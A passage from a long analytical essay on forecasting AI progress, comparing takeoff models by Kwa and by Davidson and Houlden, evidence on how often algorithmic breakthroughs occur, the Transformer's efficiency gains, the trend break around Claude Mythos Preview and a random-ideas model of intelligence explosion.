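The same term reduces the lasting effect of a jump in efficiency. Suppose a breakthrough multiplied algorithmic efficiency by 10 at the start of 2026. With $\beta$ at 0.65, the growth rate would immediately drop to about a quarter of its previous value. The 1 OOM lead would shrink to roughly 0.56 OOMs after one year and 0.14 after three, and the date of 99% automation would move by less than a month.

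That makes sense if researchers only found early what they would have found anyway, because they would have used up the easy ideas. It makes much less sense if the breakthrough opened up a new line of research. In that case the forecaster should keep the factor of 10 outside the equation for $S$, so that it raises effective compute without making further research harder. The lead then lasts, and 99% automation arrives about a year and a half earlier. A forecaster who adds jumps to a model like this needs to specify whether they make further research harder, because their size and frequency don't determine that.

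Kwa mentions breakthroughs only in his conditions for progress hitting a wall: growth in compute and human labour slows in about 2030, there are "no architectural breakthroughs", and AI companies find nothing new to usefully spend resources on. He notes that developers have scaled up several things in turn, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute that models use to answer, and that one or two more could keep progress going. The smooth trend therefore seems to include some breakthroughs already, so adding more of the same kind would count them twice.

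### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when an AI company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Compute then stays fixed, and only software improves. They count training data and the tools around a model as software, along with algorithms. One doubling of software is any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers the company can run.

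Each run goes through these steps:

1. Draw an initial speed-up, a value for the returns to research $r$, a distance to the limits of software, and a parameter $p$ for how much extra parallel labour helps.
2. Divide the recent doubling time of software, which they take to be three months, by the initial speed-up.
3. After each doubling, multiply the doubling time by $2^{p(1/r - 1)}$, which is less than 1 if $r$ is above 1.
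4. Lower $r$ by a constant amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit, and repeat.

They assume that software and compute have each contributed half of recent AI progress, so two years of software progress at the recent pace count as one year of AI progress.

| Parameter | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
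| Returns to research ($r$) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to limits (OOMs) | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Effect of parallel labour ($p$) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so the initial speed-up is as likely to be between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. The distribution gives no probability to values outside its bounds.

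With all four parameters at their medians, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the second takes about 3% less time. The returns fall below 1 after about 15 doublings, and progress begins to slow. The first year contains about 35 doublings, equivalent to a little over four years of recent AI progress.

Davidson and Houlden derive the median for $r$ by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can't look for easy gains at new hardware scales, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before full automation. The bounds are a factor of three on either side of 1.2, which puts 58% of the probability above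 1.

The next table shows how often the simulation produces several years of AI progress in a short period. The retraining version accounts for the time it takes to train new models. The gradual version starts earlier and phases in AI's speedup of research over five years.

| Version | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
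| Retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. They write that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been, and potentially more than 10 times, but "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift".

### What bounded priors do

A *bounded prior* gives no probability to values outside a chosen range. In Davidson and Houlden's main simulation, software never has more than 16 OOMs of room to improve, and they treat 1 OOM as about a year of recent AI progress, so no run can fit 30 years of progress into one year, whatever its speed-up or returns. Ten years of progress in one year is possible, but not in the 40% of runs with less than 10 OOMs of room.

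The upper bound is partly a judgement call. Davidson and Houlden estimate that automated researchers will be 2 to 6 OOMs less efficient at learning than humans. They list ways to improve on human learning, such as better data and freedom from the physical constraints of the brain, which together give another 4 to 14 OOMs. They lower the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and because some of the gains might overlap. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the room for software improvement at about 13 OOMs, "possibly more", which is within their range but above its midpoint.

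In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader asked why better data might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient and not three million times. Davidson agreed that the limits are much more uncertain than the simulation implies. He reran it with an upper bound of 16 orders of magnitude above human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from about 0% to about 10%. The upper bound, a guess about a quantity nobody has measured, has little effect on the middle of the forecast but strongly affects the chance of the most extreme acceleration.

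If a forecaster treated 6 to 16 OOMs as the middle 80% of a lognormal distribution instead of as hard limits, about 10% of runs would have more than 16 OOMs of room, 3% would have more than 20 and 0.2% would have more than 30. Even with more than 30 OOMs of room, a 30-fold year would require high returns that last almost until software reaches its limit. So the bounded prior isn't far wrong about a 30-fold year if the paradigm stays the same, but it is more misleading about a 16-fold or 20-fold one.

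Kwa's bounds affect his late tail. If each triangular distribution peaks in the middle of its range, $1/v$ exceeds 3.6 in about 10% of runs and $\beta$ exceeds 0.9 in about 4%. The draws are independent, so both happen in only about 0.4% of runs. In the comments on the METR note, a developer of the AI Futures Model called the result "implausibly confident in 99% automation before 2040". Kwa replied that his overall views were more uncertain than the model.

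Bounds on several parameters can also combine to rule out a whole kind of outcome. In Kwa's runs, algorithmic efficiency grows very fast but slower than exponentially. He attributes this to some of his parameter choices and to leaving out research taste, the skill of choosing what to work on. Once AI does nearly all of the research, his equations make the growth rate proportional to $S^{v\alpha-\beta}$ for a given amount of labour and compute, so progress accelerates by itself only if $v\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. Within his ranges, $v\alpha$ is never more than about 0.23 and $\beta$ is never less than 0.3. Wide enough ranges would allow an accelerating takeoff. Five months later, METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reviewed several possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and experiments, found the evidence for each less than overwhelming, and concluded that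 an extended and rapid acceleration was still possible.

### Uncertain parameters and random events

Both forecasts have wide ranges for most of their parameters but, like Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, leave out surprises during a run.

A wide parameter range represents ignorance about a fact that will become easier to observe. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the first doubling of software takes about 45 days if the initial speed-up is 2 and about 3 days if it is 32. A company could probably tell these apart within a few months, which would remove much of the uncertainty about that parameter. But knowing the initial speed-up would not help much in predicting whether somebody will discover a new paradigm soon afterwards.

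Widening the ranges is therefore a poor substitute for a breakthrough term. It can raise the probability of a fast takeoff by the right amount at the start, but the extra probability depends on conditions already in place. If the early doublings are slow, the forecast then gives little probability to a later surprise.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that superhuman AI might unlock a radically new kind of progress, or that the current paradigm might stop producing gains soon after full automation. Their model includes neither possibility, so they expect it to "underestimate the size of the tails in both directions", but they don't estimate by how much. A reader could add paradigm shifts by hand, for example by giving one a 2% chance and assuming that half of such shifts would lead to a 30-fold year. The probability of a 30-fold year would then rise from zero to 1%, while the 57% chance of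 a threefold year would change by no more than about one percentage point.

### How much the simplicity costs

Kwa prefers a small model because he thinks a large one is harder to understand, more sensitive to its modelling assumptions and easier to overfit. His main example is a parameter in the AI Futures Model that controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete comes faster than the one before. Changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the measure of task length is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter well, so he left it out of his model.

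A reader of the METR note tested two of Kwa's simplifications. Kwa's formula lets plentiful compute make up for scarce labour. The reader replaced it with versions in which a shortage of either holds back research, and this delayed the forecast by perhaps two years. When the reader removed software progress altogether, the model still reached 99% automation by 2045 through growth in compute alone. The model's late tail therefore depends heavily on the compute forecast and the automation curve, and Kwa agreed that the shape of the curve is very important.

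Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and argue that more sophistication wouldn't change its main conclusions. This mostly holds for the chance of three years of progress in one year, which stays between 57% and 59% across the alternative versions. But the gradual version raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%. They attribute the increase to that version's higher upper bounds for both $r$ and the distance to limits. The simple model is therefore fairly reliable for moderate accelerations but much less reliable for extreme ones, where breakthroughs would matter most.

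Another commenter on Kwa's note objected that a more precise model isn't necessarily better, because reality seems highly uncertain here. Kwa answered that forecasters shouldn't artificially widen a model's intervals to match their overall views. He thought a mismatch usually comes from factors the model leaves out, and that the forecaster has to decide whether to include them. The commenter replied that precise models tend to make people overconfident, so it would be wiser to build the uncertainty into the model. Representing breakthroughs as a separate jump or scenario would keep the reason for the extra width visible, whereas stretching $\beta$ until the tails look right would hide it.

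Later evidence suggests that one of Kwa's ranges may be too low. That range, 25% to 50% of tasks automated in January 2026, implies that AI was as useful as having 1.33 to 2 times as many researchers. In *Anthropic researcher uplift*, Kwa (2026) estimated the gain using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an overall gain of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. After allowing for complications, such as AI helping less with high-stakes code, his central estimate was about 2.5.

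That figure measures how much faster each researcher works, and a given speedup helps more than the same multiple of researchers. The AI Futures Model treats the speedup as the square root of the equivalent multiple of researchers, so working 2.5 times as fast is equivalent to having about 6 times as many researchers. Even the most aggressive combination of Kwa's February assumptions gives the equivalent of only about 3 times as many researchers by the middle of that quarter. If his July estimate is right, at least one leading company moved outside his model's range within months, without any obvious breakthrough.

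The estimate is very uncertain, because AI may write longer code for the same result and researchers may generate code they barely need. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa, suggested that the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The same calculation then gives a gain of about 1.6, equivalent to 2.5 times as many researchers, which is back inside the range.

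## What past records and efficiency gains say about the rate and size of jumps

Adding jumps to a model like Kwa's requires estimates of how often breakthroughs occur and how large they are. AI's history is too short to settle either number. The best evidence on the rate comes from fields with longer records, while much of the evidence on size comes from one event, the introduction of the Transformer.

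### Records in speedrunning

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) first studied world records from speedrun.com, a website for players who compete to finish video games as fast as possible. Their dataset covers 1,731 records in 25 categories. These records are easier to study than those on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, because they all measure time and popular games have dozens of successive records. Even the AI benchmarks with the most records had only about 15.

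Improvements shrink as records accumulate, and they follow a power law, meaning that their size is proportional to the number of past records raised to a fixed power. In the equation

$$\ln \ln \frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}} = \alpha + \beta \ln t + \varepsilon$$

$R_t$ is the $t$-th record, $\alpha$ sets the size of the first improvement, $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements shrink, and $\varepsilon$ is random scatter. For speedruns, $\beta$ is about −0.93, so doubling the number of past records roughly halves the next improvement. With the average fitted values, the first improvement typically cuts the time by 8% and the fortieth by 0.3%.

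In this *random-effects* model, each category has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, drawn from one distribution shared by all categories. Estimates for a category with few records are therefore based partly on data from the others, which matters a lot for AI benchmarks.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and forecast the size of 1,481 later improvements. Its average error was 3.20%, compared with 3.33% for a forecast of no improvement, a small but very consistent difference. The largest errors came from a few huge improvements, which every model had trouble predicting. So the method can estimate how often large improvements happen, but it is little help in predicting any particular one.

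A few of the speedruns also had a regime change, in which slow progress suddenly became fast. Erdil and Sevilla left these changes out of the model because there were too few to test any theory of them, and no series seemed to have more than one. Even this large dataset is therefore of little use for estimating how often regime changes happen.

### One improvement in fifty

Erdil and Sevilla then applied the method to 435 AI benchmarks, with 1,552 improvements on the previous best result up to November 2021. They measured progress in log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the error rate. An improvement of 0.135 units lowers a 20% error rate to about 18%, and an improvement of 1 unit lowers it to about 8%.

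They fitted the model to 254 benchmarks, leaving out the last improvement on each, and then used it to forecast that improvement. The average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. Improvements shrank more slowly than in speedrunning, with $\beta$ at about −0.57. They interpret this as a sign that the benchmarks were still far from their limits.

The estimate for large improvements comes from the scatter around the trend, which has a standard deviation of about 1 in the natural logarithm of an improvement's size. If the first improvement on a benchmark is 1 unit of log odds and $\beta$ is near −0.5, the median improvement after about 55 improvements is 0.135 units. Another improvement of 1 unit would then be 7.4 times the median, or two standard deviations above the trend, and would have a chance of about 2%. This fits the model's errors well, since about 2%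 of them are off by a factor of 7.4.

Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a short summary of the study, gives the same one-in-fifty chance for improvements more than ten times as large as recent ones. This figure is rounded up a little. The chance at a threshold of ten times is about one in 94 if the standard deviation is 1, and one in 61 with the fitted value of 1.08. It is therefore best to treat one in fifty as a maximum, as the study's conclusion does.

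### From records to years

A forecast needs a rate per year, which depends on how often records are broken. The table assumes either two or ten records a year. It applies the results to the earlier example, in which algorithmic efficiency grows 0.5 OOMs a year and the forecaster wants to know the probability of gaining 4 OOMs in five years.

| | 2 records a year | 10 records a year |
|---|---|---|
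| Large improvements per year | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Average wait | 25 years | 5 years |
| Chance of at least one in five years | 18% | 63% |
| Size of each large improvement | 1.5 OOMs | 0.3 OOMs |
| Chance of gaining 4 OOMs in five years | 6.4% | 0.7% |

The sizes differ because more frequent records must each contribute less to the same yearly trend. With this much scatter, the average improvement is about 1.65 times the median. The median record is therefore 0.15 OOMs if there are two a year and 0.03 OOMs if there are ten, and a large improvement is ten times the median. Either way, large improvements contribute about 0.06 OOMs a year, or 12% of the trend. The last row compensates for this contribution, so the expected gain stays at 2.5 OOMs.

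The same one-in-fifty figure leads to either a 6.4% or a 0.7% chance of 4 OOMs, depending on how large a typical step is, compared with 0.13% without jumps. A forecaster who quotes only the one-in-fifty figure omits the step size needed to calculate that chance.

Assuming a constant number of records a year is reasonable, because Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records in both datasets stayed roughly constant or lengthened slowly. If researchers drew their attempts at random from an unchanging pool of ideas at a constant pace, each record would be harder to beat than the last, and the gaps would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time.

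The assumption that one benchmark represents AI as a whole is much less safe. At a rate of one in fifty, about 31 of the 1,552 improvements would be large, but most of those probably affected only their own benchmark, so few would count as breakthroughs in general algorithmic efficiency. Benchmark records also rise when developers use more compute, so some large improvements may not come from better algorithms at all.

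### Why the power law remains unconfirmed

The benchmark data can't establish that improvements follow a power law. The benchmarks averaged only 3.8 improvements each, and the longest series had 13. An exponential model, in which improvements shrink by the same proportion each time, fit almost as well, with an average error of 17.3% compared with 16.9% for the power law. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that their data show diminishing returns but can't identify their form.

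A power law and exponential decay are hard to tell apart over a few improvements, but they soon separate. Suppose the two curves agree on the first and fourth improvements, with $\beta$ at −0.57. By the fiftieth, a typical improvement is still 11% of the size of the first under the power law, but only about two millionths of it under exponential decay. The one-in-fifty figure would be about right in both cases, since it depends on the scatter. But under exponential decay, even an improvement ten times the typical size would soon be too small to matter.

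Another reason the speedrunning pattern may not carry over to AI is that players may put far more effort into a new game than its early records require, so the easy gains go quickly. Erdil and Sevilla call this a "resource overhang" and aren't sure whether AI benchmarks have one. They doubt that it explains even the speedrunning pattern, because a standard equation for this process did poorly when they fitted it directly to the speedruns.

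The benchmarks have also changed since 2021. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, cites the *International AI Safety Report* for evidence that performance has accelerated and that many benchmarks have saturated. The researchers take this to suggest that recent capabilities have grown faster than linearly. Saturation also makes jumps harder to measure, because scores already close to 100% can't rise much further.

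### Discontinuities in the history of technology

AI Impacts studied the history of technology to estimate how often jumps occur. Its researchers measured each jump, or *discontinuity*, by how many years early the progress came. They called a discontinuity "large" if the progress came at least 100 years early, and "robust" if they judged it a clear departure from the past trend.

Researchers searched 38 trends for discontinuities and found ten events that produced a large, robust one in at least one trend. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of sending a message by 2,085 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons increased the energy an explosive releases for its weight by about 7,000 years' worth.

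The investigators chose these trends by starting from inventions that looked discontinuous, some of them suggested by other people, and then finding data on them. This was not a random sample, so they treat the results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends.

Even so, the rate of discontinuities differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per year or per data point. Each trend averaged 0.001 robust, large discontinuities per year, which gives a 0.5% chance of one in five years. The rate per new data point was 1.4%, which would give a 13% chance in five years at two data points a year, and 50% at ten. Many of the trends cover centuries with sparse data, so a year in them contains much less activity than a year of AI research. Counting data points might correct for this, but it assumes that a new AI model is comparable to a new ship or bridge.

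AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity also transfers badly to AI software. If algorithmic efficiency grows 0.5 OOMs a year, a 100-year discontinuity is an absurd gain of 50 OOMs, and even a ten-year one is 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000. An AI breakthrough could ruin a forecast and still fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold.

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either of its two AI cases, but this doesn't rule out a jump worth two or three years of progress. The first case was the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The second was AlexNet, the neural network that brought deep learning to prominence, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare with AlexNet's.

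AI Impacts' data on the share of progress from jumps are more useful here because they don't depend on how fast a trend moves. Robust, large discontinuities accounted for an average of 16% of each trend's logarithmic progress. If that share held for a trend of 0.5 OOMs a year, jumps would contribute 0.08 OOMs a year, close to the 0.06 from Erdil and Sevilla's benchmarks. The agreement is partly luck, since the two studies define a large improvement differently and AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to jump. Still, it suggests that jumps make up a modest part of progress in an ordinary trend.

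The exception is a change of paradigm. The telegraph exceeded the trend in how fast ships carried messages, and the atomic bomb exceeded the trend in the power of chemical explosives. Both were new kinds of technology, so the base rate for improvements within a paradigm is a poor guide to what happens when the paradigm changes. Genewein and colleagues list paradigm shifts among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. A forecaster could therefore accept a low base rate for jumps within deep learning and assign a separate probability to deep learning being replaced.

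### How much came from the Transformer

Genewein and colleagues argue that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came mostly from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for language models.

Its team first ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer. They changed one component at a time, such as the method of normalising signals inside the network, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the move from an LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of separate discoveries will therefore probably overstate their combined effect.

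The team then trained a modern Transformer, an early Transformer without the later changes, and an LSTM, each at a range of sizes. The two Transformers' performance improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later changes raised efficiency by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM improved more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage over it grows with scale. The extrapolated gap was about 77-fold at the compute of leading models in 2017 and, for an early Transformer, 352-fold at 2023 levels.

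The total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023 breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |

The team tested these extrapolated shares by varying the difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% in each direction, and the two largest items still made up most of the gain. But they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might have closed some of the gap with Transformers. Their total gain is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They suggest that better data, or many small innovations they didn't test, could explain the difference.

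Scale may explain part of the disagreement with Genewein and colleagues. At 10<sup>15</sup> computing operations, the total gain from everything the team tested was only 7.9-fold, and their estimates for better data, tokenizers (which split text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network at a time) add up to a similar amount. Several modest improvements therefore account for the gain at that scale. One breakthrough dominates only at the scale of leading models, which is the scale that matters for most forecasts.

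### A jump modelled on the Transformer

Suppose a forecaster treats the Transformer as a typical breakthrough. The study covers 2012 to 2023, so one breakthrough in 11 years gives a rate of about 0.09 a year. The size is harder to choose because it depends on the scale at which it is measured. The table applies each possible size to the five-year example, again lowering the smooth trend to keep the expected gain at 2.5 OOMs.

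| Where the forecaster measures the gain | Factor | OOMs | Chance of gaining 4 OOMs in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 7.9 | 0.9 | 4.4% |
| Leading models in 2017 | 77 | 1.9 | 12.7% |
| Leading models in 2023 | 352 | 2.5 | 19.6% |

The first two rows compare the LSTM with a modern Transformer, while the last row compares it with an early one, so the table, if anything, understates how much the gain grew. All three chances are far above the 0.13% under the smooth trend. The last chance also requires a big change to the rest of the forecast, because the smooth trend falls from 0.5 to 0.27 OOMs a year and 63% of histories have no jump to make up for the slower growth.

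The rate is even less certain than the size. If breakthroughs follow a Poisson process and a forecaster has seen exactly one in 11 years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.002 to 0.5 a year, or from one every four centuries or so to one every two years. Researchers study this period partly because the Transformer appeared in it, which also biases the estimate upwards.

The Transformer is roughly consistent with Erdil and Sevilla's results. Most of the innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that don't depend on scale contributed less than a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer's 77-fold gain is about 11 times as large as a 1.5-fold gain, which makes it about the size of Erdil and Sevilla's rare, large improvements. This is one data point, but it means a jump of nearly 2 OOMs doesn't require a different theory of progress.

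### Gains that grow with compute

A jump term usually multiplies algorithmic efficiency by a fixed number, which doesn't fit a gain that depends on compute.

According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows about 63% a year if the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. That implies that the gain is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.35. After the breakthrough, effective compute is therefore no longer just physical compute $C$ times algorithmic efficiency $A$, but

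$$E = C \times A \times k\,C^{0.35}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute now makes the breakthrough itself worth another factor of 2.2. In the record, this looks like a jump followed by a steeper slope.

The yearly gain from the old breakthrough lasts only as long as compute keeps growing. If compute growth slowed from 4.1-fold to 2-fold a year, the gain would fall from 63% to 27% a year, and with a fixed stock of chips it would be zero. Modeling the breakthrough as a fixed 352-fold jump would therefore wrongly credit developers in 2017 with a gain that was available only at 2023 scale, and wrongly credit the same gain to a company that never expanded its training runs. This matters for forecasts like Davidson and Houlden's, in which compute stays constant while software improves.

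Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. The same series of models that improves 63% a year relative to an LSTM shows no yearly improvement relative to an ordinary Transformer. In this comparison, the newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, and their advantage over the Transformer stays at about a factor of 2 at every scale. So a forecaster who measures algorithmic efficiency against an LSTM may see an exponential trend even if nobody has improved on the Transformer for years. For forecasting, the better baseline is the algorithm that developers would use if the next breakthrough didn't happen.

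Scale also affects when researchers notice a breakthrough. An idea that is very valuable in a large training run may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small one. Less compute could therefore lower the rate of jumps as well as their size, because researchers would have fewer chances to test ideas at scale.

### The faster trend since 2024

Recent changes in AI progress test whether forecasters can recognise a jump. For example, the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown faster since 2024, and now doubles about every three months instead of every seven. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time has also grown faster, doubling every three to four months, compared with about six and a half over the longer record.

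This doesn't look like a single jump, because the lead over the old trend is still growing. Two years contain about 3.4 doublings at the older pace and 8 at the newer one, so after two years the tasks are about 24 times as long as they would have been on the old trend.

The faster trend could reflect a lasting change of slope or a change in inputs. Astral Codex Ten links it to reasoning models, which fits both explanations. Developers train these models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that work. If developers used very little compute for this at first, they could increase it much faster than their total training compute. For example, raising its share of training compute from 1% to 50% would multiply reinforcement learning compute by 50, or 1.7 OOMs, on top of the growth in total training compute. The share couldn't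 rise by another factor of 50, so growth in reinforcement learning compute would have to slow once it made up a large part of the total.

On that account, the breakthrough was the discovery that reinforcement learning works well for reasoning, and the steep trend comes from developers then putting compute into it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though the models also cost much more to run. Because that gain is finite, a forecaster who extrapolates the post-2024 trend indefinitely assumes either that the slope has changed permanently or that developers will keep finding new inputs to scale up.

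### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is a cleaner case because the company has published repeated measurements. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one score, the Anthropic ECI, which is a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The scores of its leading models had risen along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

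In the system card for the model, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the breakpoint. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the underlying slopes. Progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on one new model, and with only one point after the break, a jump looks the same as a change of slope.

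The size of the departure from the trend is easier to interpret. A reader's comment on the post quotes Anthropic's later analysis, which put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, was only 1 point above that trend.

Later models provide a better test. In June, Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9, a gain of 2.4 points in about two months. The old slope would predict a gain of 2.3 points, and the two steeper slopes 4.8 and 11.2. The 95% intervals for these scores extend about 4 points on either side, so this comparison is strong evidence only against the steepest slope.

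Anthropic initially found it hard to classify the change. In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first model in the Opus line to land above the old trend, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". By September, after testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was probably "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward", which would make it a jump.

Mythos Preview's lead might still have come from a jump in inputs. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributed it to the model's larger size, since the smaller Opus 4.7 fit the earlier trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* also considers unusually heavy training compute a likely factor, but notes that one estimate of that compute roughly matches the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and hasn't published the details. Opus 5's result weakens the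 explanation based on size alone, unless Opus 5 was much larger than earlier Opus models or learned from a Mythos model's outputs.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview breaks Anthropic's own trend but shows no acceleration once other companies' models are included. *Over eight months of progress in two* found signs of errors in that analysis. Mythos Preview's lead looks more solid in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put it about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

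The jump was small compared with the Transformer, whatever caused it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that pace, five months of progress is a factor of about 2.7, or 0.4 OOMs. A somewhat larger training run could account for all of it without any breakthrough. In that case, the gain belongs in the compute forecast, and adding it to the jump term as well would count it twice.

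Mistaking the jump for a change of slope would cause a larger forecasting error. If Mythos Preview shifted the line by 5.8 points, models three years later would still be about 5.8 points above the old trend. If it raised the slope from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, they would be 40 points above the old trend, which is more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

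## The Good process, a takeoff model in which ideas arrive at random

Historical rates of discovery come from research done by people. Once AI systems do the research, a breakthrough that improves them may also bring the next breakthrough sooner, so a jump term with a fixed rate no longer fits. In October 2026, Li and colleagues analysed this case with a model they call the *Good process*, after I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. They replaced the steady progress in a smooth equation for self-improving AI with separate ideas that arrive at random. They present their numbers as illustrations of how such a process behaves, not as forecasts of AI development.

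### The smooth feedback equation

The starting point is the equation that Chan and colleagues used in September 2026. They took the growth equation that defines $r$, with $\theta$ set to 1 and $A$ standing for the quality of software, and assumed that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research labour is then $E = kA$ for some constant $k$, which gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda - \beta, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}$$

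The step $E = kA$ is easiest to defend when better software reduces the compute needed to run AI, because the same chips can then run proportionally more artificial researchers. If better software makes each researcher smarter instead, the equation also requires each one to be worth a proportionally larger number of ordinary researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

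Averaging estimates from three subfields of AI gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.39. Each doubling of $A$ then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume a first doubling of 4.5 months, based on how fast software has been making training more efficient. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

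If the doublings keep getting shorter at this rate, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and $A$ becomes infinite on a definite date. With an initial growth rate of $\ln 2/4.5$, or 0.154 a month, this *blow-up* comes after 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, and Chan and colleagues treat the blow-up as the point where the equation breaks down. The date is still a useful summary, because 93% of the time to blow-up has passed when $A$ reaches a thousand times its initial value.

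Curves of this kind have misled people before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data and wrongly predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

### A sum of shrinking waits

In the Good process, capability stays flat until an idea arrives and then jumps by a factor of $1+h$. Ideas arrive at a rate proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$, so each one raises the rate at which the next arrives. If the first idea arrives at rate $q_0$, the second arrives at rate $q_0(1+h)^{\varepsilon}$, the third at $q_0(1+h)^{2\varepsilon}$, and so on. The average wait is one divided by the rate, and the time to blow-up is the sum of all the waits:

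$$\zeta = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{e_n}{q_0\,(1+h)^{\varepsilon n}}$$

Each $e_n$ is an independent random number from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. For ideas that double capability ($h = 1$), the initial rate is one idea every 4.5 months, and the first few terms are as follows.

| Idea | Capability before it arrives | Average wait (months) | Average total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
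| 1 | 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.43 | 7.93 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.62 | 10.55 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 12.55 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.53 | 14.08 |
| 6 | 32 | 1.16 | 15.25 |

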